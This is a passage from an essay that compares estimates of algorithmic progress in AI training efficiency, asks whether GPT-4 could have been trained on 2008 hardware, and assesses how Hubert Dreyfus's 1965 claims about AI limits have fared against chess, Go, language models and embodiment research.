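The factor of 44 is somewhat uncertain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also had to smooth the schedule for shrinking the later networks' training steps, and this alone often changed those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

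"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold, which implies a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 80% of the total. Moore's law explains only about a factor of ten of the growth in physical compute. The rest came largely from bigger budgets and from chips that suited neural networks, so the 80% can't all be credited to progress in hardware.

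### Estimates for language models

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to published results because they could not retrain hundreds of old language models. A model's prediction error falls roughly as a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and looked for the factors that best fitted models published from 2012 to 2023.

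Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of N and D add together. If effective weights doubled every 20 months and effective text every 14, effective compute would double every 1/(1/20 + 1/14) months, or about 8.2. The actual estimate of the doubling time was about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. A therefore grew about threefold a year, and probably by a factor between 1.8 and 5.3. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that growth in physical compute had contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms.

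Newer models tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the date from the effect of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the total gain tenfold. Spread over a decade, that reduction would lower the yearly factor only from about 2.8 to 2.2.

Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher. Ho and a different group of colleagues measured progress at a fixed level of general ability across many tests, instead of a fixed prediction error on ordinary text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year for what it called catch-up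 progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match a model's abilities falls once that model exists.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly growth in A | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Accuracy on photographs | 1.7 | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 3 | 27 |
| Ho and others, December 2025 | Ability across many tests | 6 | 216 |
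| MIRI team, December 2025 | Ability of an existing model | 16 to 60 | 4,096 to 216,000 |

These four figures don't all measure the same quantity. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that people broadly agree that algorithms are important but that it is hard to say how important. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what to count as algorithmic progress.

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out later steps such as training on people's ratings or teaching a model to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using up to ten times the pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. Estimates based on test scores can include such gains, which estimates based on text prediction mostly miss. But test scores can also rise because developers have trained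 their models for the tests.

Catch-up estimates are also high for other reasons. The first model to reach a given level of ability is seldom efficient, because its developers were focused on reaching that level, while the later model in the comparison is usually the most efficient anyone has made. Later developers can also train on text written by stronger models, which the first developers did not have. Catch-up progress is real, and measuring it helps predict how soon an ability will become cheap, but it overstates how much less compute the first developers would have needed with better ideas alone.

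### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

The formula E = A × C assumes that A is the same for a small project as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

In a small transformer, most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. These included new activation functions, new ways of marking word order and new rules for adjusting the weights. The savings also overlapped. Compared with an LSTM, the standard kind of recurrent network before the transformer, all the tested improvements together saved a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, still gave a total factor of less than 100, whereas the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000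 for 2012 to 2023.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute used by notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. By 2023, when such models used about 10^22 FLOP, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

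The other improvement that grew with scale was the better balance between weights and text that DeepMind found with Chinchilla, which contributed another factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of that total. For a project with only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms gave a factor of perhaps 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would provide.

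A simple case shows why this breaks the formula. Suppose an old method's error falls in proportion to C^−0.08 and a new method's in proportion to C^−0.10, and that they do equally well with one unit of compute. To match the new method with C units, the old one needs C^1.25, so A, the ratio of the two amounts, is C^0.25. A is therefore 10 at 10^4 units, 100 at 10^8 and 1,000 at 10^12.

Suppose a laboratory already uses the new method and raises its compute from 10^8 to 10^12 units. This raises A tenfold, although nobody has discovered anything. On a chart of A by year, the increase would look like algorithmic progress.

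The measured rate also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all share one further improvement, which doubles efficiency at any size. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow compared with transformers that lack the improvement. A forecaster who measures progress against an old method can therefore report rapid gains for years after researchers have stopped finding better methods.

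If A were the same at every scale, the logarithm of E would be the logarithm of A plus the logarithm of C, so hardware and ideas would each have a definite share of the gain. When A depends on C, some of the gain requires both the idea and the compute, as in the SAT experiment, and that part can't be assigned to either alone.

On these figures, more compute alone or better methods alone would have brought only modest gains, and progress on the scale of the past decade took both. An LSTM trained with the compute of a notable 2023 model would have done about as well as the newer methods with 4 × 10^18 FLOP, only six times what AlexNet used in 2012. The newer methods limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained a factor of 20.

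These conclusions rest on small experiments. The largest network had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly a 100,000-fold increase in compute. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the factor of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to enlarge transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so LSTMs may be better than they look. Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data, and they cite Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, who argued in September 2026 that recent progress in pretraining comes mostly from data.

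There is also some evidence that small projects can gain more than a factor of 20. Entrants in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error on fixed hardware set 21 successive records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 3 by May 2025. But the contest measures time, so it also rewards programs that keep the chips busier, even if they perform the same number of operations.

### GPT-4 on the fastest computer of 2008

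These estimates can help show whether better ideas would have been enough to build GPT-4 on 2008 hardware. The arithmetic below is a rough calculation made for this report, not a published estimate.

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The fastest computer of 2008, Roadrunner, did about 10^15 FLOP/s. Repeating the training run on it would have taken 2 × 10^10 seconds, or about 630 years. But developers have found more efficient methods since GPT-4. If researchers in 2008 had somehow received three further years of such gains as well as everything that went into GPT-4, the time would have depended on the yearly rate:

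| Yearly growth in A | Compute needed after three years | Time at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 630 years |
| 3 | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 23 years |
| 6 | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 years |
| 16 | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 8 weeks |

A would have to grow by a factor of about 8.6 a year for the run to fit into a single year, which is between the central estimate of 6 and the bottom of the catch-up range. So whether the hardware of 2008 ruled out a system like GPT-4 depends on the growth rate of A, the least certain number in the calculation.

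The shorter times are probably too optimistic because the calculation uses Roadrunner's peak speed, and large training runs usually achieve well under half of a machine's peak. At a third of peak speed, 8 weeks becomes about 6 months and 3 years becomes 9 years.

Memory would have been another obstacle. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times that. Programmers would have had to split the network across a great many processors, each with little memory, and the processors would have spent much of their time exchanging data.

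Researchers would also have needed training text. By the rule of 20 tokens for each weight, a run of 7 × 10^23 FLOP needs about 1.5 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^21 FLOP needs about 130 billion. The web of 2008 may have held enough raw text for either, but nobody had collected and cleaned it for this purpose. Some of the efficiency gains since GPT-4 also come from training on the output of stronger models, which did not exist in 2008. Their absence weakens the 8-week figure most, because that figure uses a catch-up rate.

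It is also unclear whether the yearly rates apply. The estimate of 3 is an average over a period that includes the arrival of the transformer, but GPT-4 was already a transformer. If most of the gain over that period came from one design change and from larger budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the three years after GPT-4 may have added less than a factor of 27 in pretraining. The highest catch-up rate, 60, would shorten the run to about a day, which is hard to believe. This is a good reason not to apply catch-up rates to a machine on which nobody had yet built the first model.

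The calculation also covers only one successful run. Each run would have taken eight weeks, so a group with sole use of the world's fastest computer could have tested about six full-size designs a year.

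## How Dreyfus's claims have fared

Dreyfus's 1965 claims were specific enough to check. The record mostly supports the narrow reading of his thesis, that no program can have general human intelligence by applying hand-written rules to explicit facts. The broad reading, that no digital computer can have such intelligence, has failed on every hard task he named, although nobody has yet built a machine that does everything people can.

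| Claim in 1965 | What happened, and with what kind of program | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic programs would stall | They did, short of general intelligence | Supported | Not tested |
| Chess would yield only to a small extent | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, using search and mostly hand-written knowledge | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Go would yield only to a small extent | AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, using search and trained neural networks | Supported | Contradicted |
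| Ordinary language was intractable | Useful translation came in the 2000s and fluent conversation in the early 2020s, from programs trained on text | Supported | Contradicted |
| Varied and distorted patterns were intractable | Trained neural networks recognised them well by about 2015 | Supported | Contradicted |
| People should work with machines in the short run | Good advice for decades, and still good for many tasks | Not tested | Not tested |

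### The claims one by one

Programs that followed hand-written rules stalled, which Dreyfus foresaw but several leaders of the field did not. Nobody extended the General Problem Solver to everyday problems, and Cyc did not acquire common sense from millions of rules. But symbolic programs such as SAT solvers kept improving at hard combinatorial problems with exact rules, where Dreyfus had expected programs to succeed to "only a small extent".

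Dreyfus also listed chess among the "uncomputable games". *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) reconstructs his reasoning as a process of elimination. A computer might play by following every possible line to the end, but Shannon had estimated at least 10^120 possible games. It might instead use a mathematical shortcut, as the British machine Nimrod did for the game of nim in 1951.

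In nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows hold 3, 4 and 5 matches, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary. A player wins by always leaving an even number of ones in each column, so Nimrod did not need to look ahead. In this example the middle column has a single one, so the right move is to take two matches from the row of three, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

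Nobody knows such a shortcut for chess. The remaining option was to use rules of thumb to discard unpromising moves. Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts recognise promising moves without following rules that anyone could write down.

Even if Dreyfus was right about experts, this only rules out perfect play. A program can beat the world champion by making fewer mistakes than he does. Deep Blue did so in 1997, and Hippke's experiments suggest that a 1994 desktop computer could have done it with a better program. People had written most of the chess knowledge in these programs, so chess counts against Dreyfus on both readings.

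Martin and Williams partly defend Dreyfus by pointing out that Deep Blue also stored 700,000 games played by grandmasters. When it recognised a position, it gave extra weight to moves that strong players had chosen and that had led to wins, and it sometimes played such a move without searching. This let it draw on experts' skill without anyone turning that skill into rules, a possibility Dreyfus had not considered. But exact positions seldom recur after the opening, so the stored games can't explain most of Deep Blue's strength.

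Go fits Dreyfus's view of expertise much better. In the late 1990s a strong player could give the best programs a head start of 25 stones and still win. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo used one neural network, first trained on about 30 million positions from human games, to suggest plausible moves. Another network estimated who was ahead, and a search examined the consequences of moves. This resembles Dreyfus's distinction between zeroing in on promising moves and counting out their consequences. No programmer had written the rules for zeroing in, although AlphaGo did run on digital computers.

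Progress in language also came from learning. Bar-Hillel had thought a program could work out which kind of "pen" holds a toy box only by a trick that would fail on the next example. In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues published a test made up of such examples. In one, the reader is told "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer. By 2019 a language model answered about 90% of these questions correctly. This doesn't prove that it had common sense, since patterns in the use of words may be enough to answer many of them. But Dreyfus had called language in everyday situations "totally intractable" for digital computers, and this kind of ambiguity was one of his main reasons.

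From about 2000, many websites asked visitors to read distorted letters, because people could recognize these patterns and programs could not. In 2014 Google reported that a neural network read the hardest versions correctly 99.8% of the time.

Dreyfus considered an idea close to the one behind this success, but dismissed it. He quoted the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who said that the most important kind of learning was still untouched because no program could generate its own test features. Dreyfus replied that even this might be too optimistic, because one program already generated features and he thought its method of recognition was as rigid as the others'. Yet networks that learn their own features later solved most of the problem, once they had enough layers and examples.

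His example of betting on horses has been tested too. From the 1980s the gambler William Benter used a statistical program to bet on races in Hong Kong, and in 1994 he reported five years of significant profits. Dreyfus had said that no program could account for every fact that might matter, and Benter's did not. Benter got around this by combining its estimates with the public betting odds, which reflected what thousands of people knew. If some of them had heard about a horse's allergy, the odds would shift. The program still relied on people for such facts, but nobody had to list them for it.

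Dreyfus recommended that people and machines work together, and others had made similar proposals. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting goals and judging results while computers did the routine work. In an article that Muehlhauser quotes, Licklider thought this partnership might last 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

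Dreyfus predicted that a chess player who could have a machine count out the possible moves would be "a formidable opponent". He was right for a long time. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. As chess programs improved, people had less to add to their play.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the machine and to hurt where the machine was better. Dreyfus's advice was therefore sound for the machines of his time and for several decades after, but it stops applying to each task once machines do that task better than people.

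### Was he right in 1965?

Historians of AI have disagreed about Dreyfus. Pamela McCorduck's history gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus argued badly, was misinformed and deserved to be ignored. Daniel Crevier wrote in 1993 that time had proven "the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments", and that researchers might have acted on them much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

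Muehlhauser expected to side with McCorduck, partly because he doubted that a Heidegger specialist would have much to offer on AI. But after reading the 1965 paper, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that the few AI researchers who replied often misrepresented the paper.

In a 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh credited Dreyfus with noticing the cycle of success, excitement and disappointment, and with understanding why ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition would cause trouble. They thought his main mistake was to push his predictions to extremes. He wrote that the limit might be near and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and he did not foresee that researchers would invent methods to overcome the problems he described.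 Armstrong and his colleagues also thought that a reader in 1965 would have had good reasons to doubt an outsider who contradicted the experts, so they mainly concluded that the experts should have been less certain.

One critic of this assessment compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, arguing that someone who always says "never" will often be right about a field whose researchers make extravagant promises, and that a single success is poor evidence of skill. The objection is weak because Dreyfus did not predict failure everywhere. He expected computers to succeed in two of his four areas, and one of his examples was checkers, where the program Chinook won the world title in 1994. He was fairly good at sorting tasks into easy and hard ones, but much worse at judging how long the hard ones would stay out of reach.

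How much credit Dreyfus deserves also depends on what he was criticising. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely, and that the rest of the paper makes clear he meant one programmed by the symbolic methods of the day. In an online debate about this, one side took his words as a comment on the algorithms then available. The other pointed to the summary of the 1965 paper, where Dreyfus says progress in the two hard areas must wait for an entirely different sort of computer.

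The text better supports the second side. In a footnote about machines that could handle everyday, non-formal tasks, Dreyfus wrote that "such machines could not be digital computers". He was a little more open in his 1972 book, where he wrote that the attempt to program digital computers "to exhibit fully formed adult intelligence must fail". That might leave room for a program that starts out ignorant and learns, but he had already discussed learning programs in 1965 without making an exception for them.

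A better defence than loose wording is that Dreyfus was roughly right about how the system would have to be organised. He adopted Shannon's suggestion of a computer in which no single component has a simple, easily described job, and a neural network is organised in much this way. But he was wrong that this required another type of hardware, since neural networks usually run as programs on digital machines. He had rejected simulating such a device on a digital computer only because he thought it impractical. Neural networks imitate the brain too loosely to need equations describing it, and faster machines made the calculations feasible.

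Dreyfus's memory of his own claims was also selective. Martin and Williams describe Dreyfus's television appearance with the philosopher Daniel Dennett the day after Deep Blue's victory. Dennett said Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had said from the beginning that computers could in principle play at world-championship level. The 1965 paper implies this, because it says a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But it also says computers would make little progress with chess in practice, which he did not mention on television.

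### Neural networks, bodies and first steps

Dreyfus kept revising his case as the field changed. In a 1986 book, he and his brother Stuart described the stages of learning a skill. A new driver changes gear at a fixed speed, a more experienced one listens to the engine, and an expert simply changes gear at the right moment. In a 1998 lecture, Dreyfus used these stages to explain why symbolic AI had failed. He argued that asking experts for their rules forces them back to what beginners do, so the resulting program performs like a beginner.

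Chess and checkers posed a problem for this theory. According to the lecture notes, Dreyfus said that Arthur Samuel's checkers program was stalled below expert level after 35 years, but another program, Chinook, had won the world title more than three years before the lecture. Brey defends the theory against the example of Deep Blue by arguing that chess is unusual, because its possibilities are finite for practical purposes and a program can concentrate on the promising ones. Medicine and economics have no such fixed set of moves. This is a fair limit on what can be concluded from chess, but in making the argument Brey also concedes that a program can outperform experts without going through their stages of learning.

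Dreyfus welcomed neural networks because they did not depend on rules from experts. According to Brey, he thought their basic assumptions were compatible with his own view of intelligence, since a network's knowledge is a trained ability rather than a list of facts. But he was still pessimistic, for a reason he gave in 1988 and again in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). A network has to generalise from past cases to new ones, and only some of the similarities between them matter. Brey's example is a person who has only eaten apples indoors and has to decide whether they are edible outdoors. Almost anything the person knows might be relevant to such a decision.

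In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told a story about an army project to show how a neural network can learn the wrong distinction. The network was trained to spot tanks in photographs, but it supposedly learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a different day from those without. The story may be a legend, but in 2018 researchers found a similar mistake in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, which had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

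According to Brey, Dreyfus's argument implies that to generalise as people do, a network would need to have something like the complexity of the brain and acquire its knowledge by growing up in a humanlike body. The first requirement was partly a claim about hardware, and it has held up well, since networks improved greatly as they grew to billions of weights. The second has held up less well, because language models acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text alone.

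In a 1965 footnote, Dreyfus mentioned the idea that intelligence requires a body but declined to defend it. He began defending it in 1967. Brey finds the position unclear. It might mean that a mind can't be intelligent without a body, which is implausible for abstract thought, because people who lose the use of their limbs can still reason. Or it might mean that intelligence can develop only with the help of a body, which is more plausible, because children first use words and numbers for things they can see and handle.

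The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a case that bears on the second version. Madeleine, a woman born blind and unable to use her hands, had learned a great deal from books others read to her. Lenat, who led the Cyc project, cited her as evidence that a mind needs very little body. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that moved around in the world. The sociologist Harry Collins, who reviewed the 1992 book, thought taking part in a society's language mattered more than having a typical body.

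Dreyfus's 2007 paper "Why Heideggerian AI Failed" examined the work of researchers who had followed his advice. The title refers to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people first encounter things as useful or threatening in whatever they are doing. Philip Agre and David Chapman of MIT had written Pengi, a program for playing a video game. It identified things by their role at the moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and kept no general map of the game. Rodney Brooks had built robots that reacted directly to what their sensors detected. Dreyfus liked the absence of internal descriptions, but he objected that programmers had still chosen the features to which each system responded, so it could not respond if something else became important.

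Dreyfus saw more promise in Walter Freeman's research on smell in rabbits. Freeman found that when a rabbit learns a new smell, the pattern of brain activity for a familiar one changes, as if learning one thing adjusted the significance of the rest. Dreyfus still concluded that a machine would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving, and he doubted that anyone could build one.

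The philosopher Michael Wheeler, whom Dreyfus had criticised, replied that this made the problem look more uniform than it is. A robot can respond to what matters within one type of situation because its designers built it for that situation, but moving between types is difficult. Language models have since provided a stronger reply to Dreyfus, because they can switch from a recipe to a legal contract without a body or a designer's list of relevant features. This reply doesn't cover the part of his argument about physical action.

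Dreyfus returned to his oldest theme in 2012 with "A History of First Step Fallacies". The fallacy is to infer from a first success that more work of the same kind will eventually reach the goal. He credited the idea to Bar-Hillel, who had warned that machine translation researchers had solved many problems, "but just the simplest ones". The fallacy's name was in use by 1982, when a *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes applied it to the assumption that a simple working system is the first step towards an intelligent machine. Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible.

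Dreyfus was right that an early success proves nothing, but it can still be evidence. Suppose an approach that will eventually succeed passes an early test 90% of the time, and one that will stall passes it 60% of the time. Someone who gives the approach a 20% chance of succeeding should raise this to about 27% after one pass and about 65% after five, if the five tests are independent. As Bar-Hillel had noticed, five translation programs that all handle easy sentences amount to little more than one test. A series of results on increasingly hard tasks provides much more evidence.

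In 1965 Dreyfus inferred from a few years of slow progress that the limit might be near. The slowdown was evidence against the methods of the day, but it was little evidence about methods that nobody had tried on a large scale. His timing in 2012 was also unlucky, because AlexNet won the ImageNet competition that autumn.

### Do language models refute him or bear him out?

Dreyfus died in 2017, the year Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer. Language models are digital programs that handle context and ambiguity, which refutes the broad reading of his claims about language. But nobody wrote the rules by which they do this, which supports the narrow reading. Much of the recent dispute is instead about whether these systems understand anything.

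*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, but objects to how they do it. A transformer calculates which words are relevant to each other by multiplying lists of numbers, whereas people find things relevant because they care about something. This difference does not limit what a transformer can do. Dreyfus recognised in 1965 that a different process might produce the same results.

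Others give up Dreyfus's argument but keep his conclusion. A 2023 essay in the New Statesman argues that his critique is no longer enough because language models differ so much from the AI he attacked, and turns instead to Hegel's account of life and mind. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, argue that much of the meaning of language lies in common patterns of use, which models reproduce without having minds. If that is correct, Dreyfus overestimated how much of language depends on a speaker's body and needs at the moment of speaking. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise grants that people can't tell ordinary conversation with a model from conversation with a person, then discusses what such a system is, if not an agent.

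Martin and Williams connect language models to Deep Blue's store of grandmaster games because both draw on records of what intelligent people did, without anyone first turning those records into general rules. This connection explains how a program without a body might benefit from human experience, and it is the most useful amendment to Dreyfus's argument. But it does not cover every case, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessors without using any human games, and language models have improved at mathematics through trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

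In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid conclude that systems combining learning with written rules have come closer to disproving Dreyfus's claims but have not disproved them. They think such systems display common sense and ethical reasoning in an "almost imposter-type way". For example, a self-driving car may hit a pole to avoid a person, but only because its designers decided that it should. They also admit that common sense has no official definition, which makes it hard to say what would count as a disproof.

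Their standard is much higher than the one Dreyfus set. In 1965 he set aside whether robots could fall in love and asked about simple abilities found in children and sometimes in animals, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. Digital computers now do all of these. People can reasonably ask for ethical reasoning or real understanding as well, but even if computers failed at those, his claims about reading and games would still be wrong.

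Disappointing products are weak evidence for either side. *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence*, by Hugh Brosnahan (Quillette, 2025), draws a philosophical lesson from the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 and presents Dreyfus as having foreseen it. Brosnahan inferred a limit from a pause in progress, as Dreyfus did in 1965, but within about a year OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which was far better at research-level mathematics.

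### What the embodiment argument predicts

Many who still hold that intelligence needs a body do not say what a system without one will fail to do. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) comes closer than most to doing so. It attributes hallucination, in which a model confidently makes false statements, to the structure of transformers, which relate words to each other without living in the world the words describe. If so, hallucination should persist no matter how large the models become or how people train them.

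OpenAI researchers offered a rival explanation in September 2025, arguing that models guess because the usual tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. On this view, different scoring should make models say "I don't know" more often and state fewer falsehoods, without a body or any change to their structure. Developers can test this directly. People also state falsehoods with confidence, so the structural explanation is harder to test unless its supporters name an error rate that no transformer will fall below.

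Another possible prediction is that a program trained only on text will not understand bodily matters. In a reply published with Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, Andreas Matthias objects that language models already reason about bodily functions, emotions and fears without a body.

More careful measurements give the embodiment side some support. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings matched people's well on qualities such as how emotional a word is, less well on what things look or smell like, and least well on which parts of the body people use to act on them. Text therefore seems to leave something out, as Dreyfus would have expected. But models that had also learned from pictures did better on visual qualities, so more data helped there without a human body.

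Physical skill is the fairest test of Dreyfus's own view. In his 1998 lecture he said that children learn about water by playing with it, and that they acquire thousands of typical cases and a set of skills rather than a theory. If he was right, a robot that has learned only from text and video should be clumsy at pouring, wiping and carrying until it has practised a great deal.

The results so far are mixed. In 2023 DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a network trained on text and pictures from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for an earlier system that had learned mainly from robot recordings. Knowledge from the web transferred to physical action, although Dreyfus leaned towards the view that abstract thought grows out of bodily skill. But RT-2 still needed the robot recordings, and the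 web data did not teach it new movements. A clearer test would be whether a robot with no practice at housework could wash the dishes in a stranger's kitchen.
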